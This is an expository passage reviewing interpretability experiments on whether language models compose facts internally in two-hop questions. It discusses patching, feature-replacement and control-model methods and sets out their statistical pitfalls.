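*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tested each lookup separately in three Llama 2 models. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

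For the first lookup, one experiment measured how strongly the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to Stevie Wonder. The entity recall score is the log probability of the first token of his name when that state is converted directly into a prediction. The experiment then tested whether his score was higher for this prompt than for one that described someone else, either by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'").

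For the second lookup, they asked whether a stronger representation of Wonder would make the model treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity of its predictions after the two prompts with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ [H(p₂, p₁) + H(p₁, p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the next token after the one-hop and two-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which is lower when two sets of predictions agree. They then calculated whether consistency would rise if they moved the state x a tiny distance in the direction that most increases the recall score R:

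new state = x + α∇R(x)

The table gives the share of prompts with the expected result, at whichever layer had the highest share. Chance is 50%.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First lookup, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second lookup | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first lookup but not on the second. Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. When the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, the second test succeeded for 82–89% of prompts.

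For the smallest model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts when the comparison was with another song. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance rate of 25%. But with individual success rates of 71% and 64%, both tests would succeed about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64) even if their results were unrelated. The combined figure therefore doesn't show that the model uses Wonder on the same prompts where it identifies him.

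The second test also records only the direction of the change, so the effect on the model's predictions could be far too small to alter the answer. The paper acknowledges that the route it studies may not be the one that largely determines the output.

Biran and colleagues did change models' answers, using questions that a model had answered wrongly despite knowing both facts. They saved a state from a later layer and inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer. This "back-patching" gives the model more layers to finish the computation. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of the two layers led to the correct answer. This fits their explanation that models often identify the bridge too late to look up the second fact.

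This measure is generous because only one pair of layers has to work, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right name by accident, and the patches were independent, 39% of questions would have at least one success. Back-patching states from unrelated questions would give a baseline. Choosing the pair of layers on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would be better still. Biran and colleagues note that the method isn't yet practical for answering questions, because they can't choose the layers in advance.

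A more general difficulty is that a state contains more than the bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) measures influence as

effect = P(correct answer, normal run) − P(correct answer, patched run)

where the patched run contains one state from a run with random noise added to the subject's name. Suppose a model has linked "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. Noise in the title would weaken that link too, so the patch would lower the probability of "Yoko Ono" even if the model never used Lennon. An effect at this position shows that the model needs something from the state, which could be the song title itself.

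### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues made a more specific change. They replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". To find these representations, they built a simplified copy of the model from 30 million features, each of which is active for only some inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. They identified the Texas features from the prompt about Dallas and the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then made the change in the original model.

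They also suppressed groups of features without replacing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features instead made the model give answers that weren't capitals. These selective effects make it unlikely that the interventions simply disrupted the model.

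A replacement can still mislead if it also contains the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the features for California separate from those for saying "Sacramento". The risk is greater when researchers replace a whole state. In "The spouse of the performer of 'Halo' is", the model reads "spouse" before it reaches the song, so its state at the end of the title might already contain Jay-Z as well as Beyoncé. Moving that state into the question about "Imagine" could simply copy Jay-Z's name.

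A better test would take the state from "The birthplace of the performer of 'Halo' is". The model doesn't need to identify Beyoncé's spouse to complete that prompt, so if it then answered "Jay-Z", it must have looked him up after the replacement. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* similarly takes its replacement states from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the entity's name.

Researchers should also count changes to the predicted answer separately from other changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does this for a model that works through a sequence in internal states instead of words. At the third position tested, swapping in a state from another problem changed 91% of the answers, but only 72% became the other problem's answer. The other 19% are evidence that the swap influenced the answer, but not that it successfully replaced the original state's content.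 *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) scores changes to written steps in the same way and adds control patches at random positions.

### When two routes contribute

When researchers replace Texas, the direct route from Dallas to Austin is still available, and this affects the result. Suppose, for example, that each route adds to an answer's score, the route through the state always adds 3, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

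| Direct route from Dallas | Original scores | Scores after replacing Texas with California | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to Austin | Austin 5, Sacramento 0 | Austin 2, Sacramento 3 | Sacramento |
| Adds 4 to Austin | Austin 7, Sacramento 0 | Austin 4, Sacramento 3 | Austin |

With the weaker direct route, the answer changes as predicted, even though the model would have answered "Austin" without Texas. The answer stays the same with the stronger direct route, although the route through Texas contributed 3 of the original 7 points. Measuring the probabilities of both capitals before and after the change would therefore reveal more than checking only the final answer.

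The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. Activating California at double strength would add 6 points, and the model would answer "Sacramento" in both rows. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to use stronger activations when the replacement wasn't a US state. A result obtained this way shows that the model can use the new bridge, but it is weaker evidence of how much the original bridge contributed.

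Suppressing the model's representation of Texas without replacing it tests whether the model needs this intermediate answer. If the model still answers "Austin", it can reach the answer by another route. But that route may have become more active only because of the suppression, so the model may still have used Texas in the original run.

### Why a pattern needs a control model

A pattern decoded from a model's internal states can look like reasoning even if the model lacks the mechanism supposed to produce it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) studied Coconut and CODI, two kinds of model that replace written reasoning with a series of internal states called latent thoughts. The model feeds each thought back in as input for the next. Earlier researchers had decoded Coconut's thoughts while it looked for a path through a graph. The thoughts seemed to spread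 over several possible nodes and then narrow to the right one, which looked like a systematic search.

Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with the same sequence of lessons and the same number of extra positions, but without feeding its thoughts back into it. The control showed the same search-like pattern. When they kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the lessons, the pattern reversed. In arithmetic, they could decode correct intermediate results from the control more often than from CODI. These patterns are therefore not evidence that feeding thoughts back makes the model search or calculate step by step.

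They then removed the thoughts altogether. The models were versions of GPT-2 small, trained separately for each task.

| Model | Graph accuracy | Graph accuracy without thoughts | Arithmetic accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
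| Coconut, lessons mixed up | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut solved the graph task almost as well without its thoughts, even though they looked like a search. To check whether the model used the thoughts when they were present, Aswal and colleagues gave it a different prompt and inserted the thoughts from the original one. This did almost nothing to restore the original answer on the graph task but had a strong effect in arithmetic.

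Aswal and colleagues also amplified the parts of each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, by a factor of up to 100. In arithmetic, amplifying random parts changed about as many answers, so those changes aren't evidence that the chosen parts had a special role. On the graph task, amplifying the chosen parts changed more answers than amplifying random ones, both in Coconut and in the control without feedback. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. They also warn that interventions can push a model into states it wouldn't normally enter, and that several explanations can fit the same effect.

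These experiments used small models with an unusual design, so they don't show that the bridge entities decoded from Mistral were unused. Researchers could build a similar control for two-hop questions by training a copy of a model on the same single-hop facts and on shuffled composed answers, which it could only memorize. If Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity as often in this copy as in a model that composes, the decoding rate would not be evidence of composition.

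### Replacement tests from 2026

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) replaced only part of a model's state, to limit disturbance to other information. The researchers ran a looped model for six passes on chains of ten facts. They located the part of a state from which they could read the current bridge, and replaced it with the same part from another chain. When they did this between the second and fifth passes, the model gave the final answer that belonged to the other bridge in 79–97% of cases.

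A control experiment patched in a state from a different context that represented the same entity. The answer then mostly stayed the same, so the patching itself wasn't causing the changes. Earlier work on two-hop questions had found evidence that states representing the same bridge entity are interchangeable across contexts, and this result extends that evidence to ten hops.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested larger pretrained models by replacing the old bridge with the new one, and the reverse. After ordinary fine-tuning, inserting the new bridge raised accuracy to 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3, as it had raised accuracy in Qwen2.5. In models trained with the paper's own method, putting the old bridge back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall, because it shows the models giving the answers that belonged to the inserted bridge,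 while the fall could include other errors.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that reads images. Shown a Canadian flag, the model answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When the researchers changed the internal components related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". They also tested 40 longer chains, in which the question was about the capital of the flag's country. Changing the country alone could redirect the answer, but changing the capital as well did so more reliably. Replacing the whole internal state produced the intended answer every time, but this is weak evidence about the intermediate answer because the replacement changed everything else in the state too.

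Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a set of patterns inside Claude called the J-space. Once the pattern for France is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If one intermediate answer can lead to several second facts, Claude is less likely to be relying on a separate stored answer for each question. Anthropic also found that Claude doesn't need the J-space to recall simple facts, so a useful further test would be to block it and compare single-hop with two-hop accuracy. Readable patterns of this kind still need causal checks. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which the J-space seemed to show a strategy that interventions did not support.

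Researchers outside OpenAI can't run these tests on GPT-6 Astra, because they have no access to its internal states. Subramani's evidence that the model composes facts comes only from its answers.

### Using an intervention with a shortcut filter

The SOCRATES filter would remove the question about Dallas, because many web pages mention both Dallas and Austin. Removing it would be justified, because the model does have a direct route from Dallas to Austin. But the replacement test shows that the model also uses Texas. Interventions can therefore provide evidence of latent composition on questions that a filter has to discard.

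A filter can also rule out explanations that an intervention can't. If a model guesses a university's country from its name, replacing the model's internal representation of that country would change the anthem it gives, just as it would if the model had known the country. Only the test for name clues checks for this kind of guessing.

The two methods give the clearest result when researchers apply them to the same question:

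| Result of the replacement | Head and answer never appear together in the text searched | Head and answer do appear together |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the new bridge's answer | Strong evidence that the bridge led to the original answer | The bridge contributes, but a direct association may have been enough |
| The model keeps the original answer | The search missed a link, or the intervention missed the bridge | A direct association is likely, unless the intervention missed the bridge |

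Replacement could extend SOCRATES, which already has the filter and the decoding test. It could confirm that the high scores on country questions depend on the bridge, and find the cause of the low scores on year questions. Researchers could take year questions that a model answers wrongly and insert the model's internal state for the correct year, saved from a neutral sentence. If accuracy rose sharply, the model had probably failed to work out the year or had represented it in a form it couldn't use. If accuracy stayed low, and the same method worked for countries, the model more likely had trouble recalling what happened in that year.
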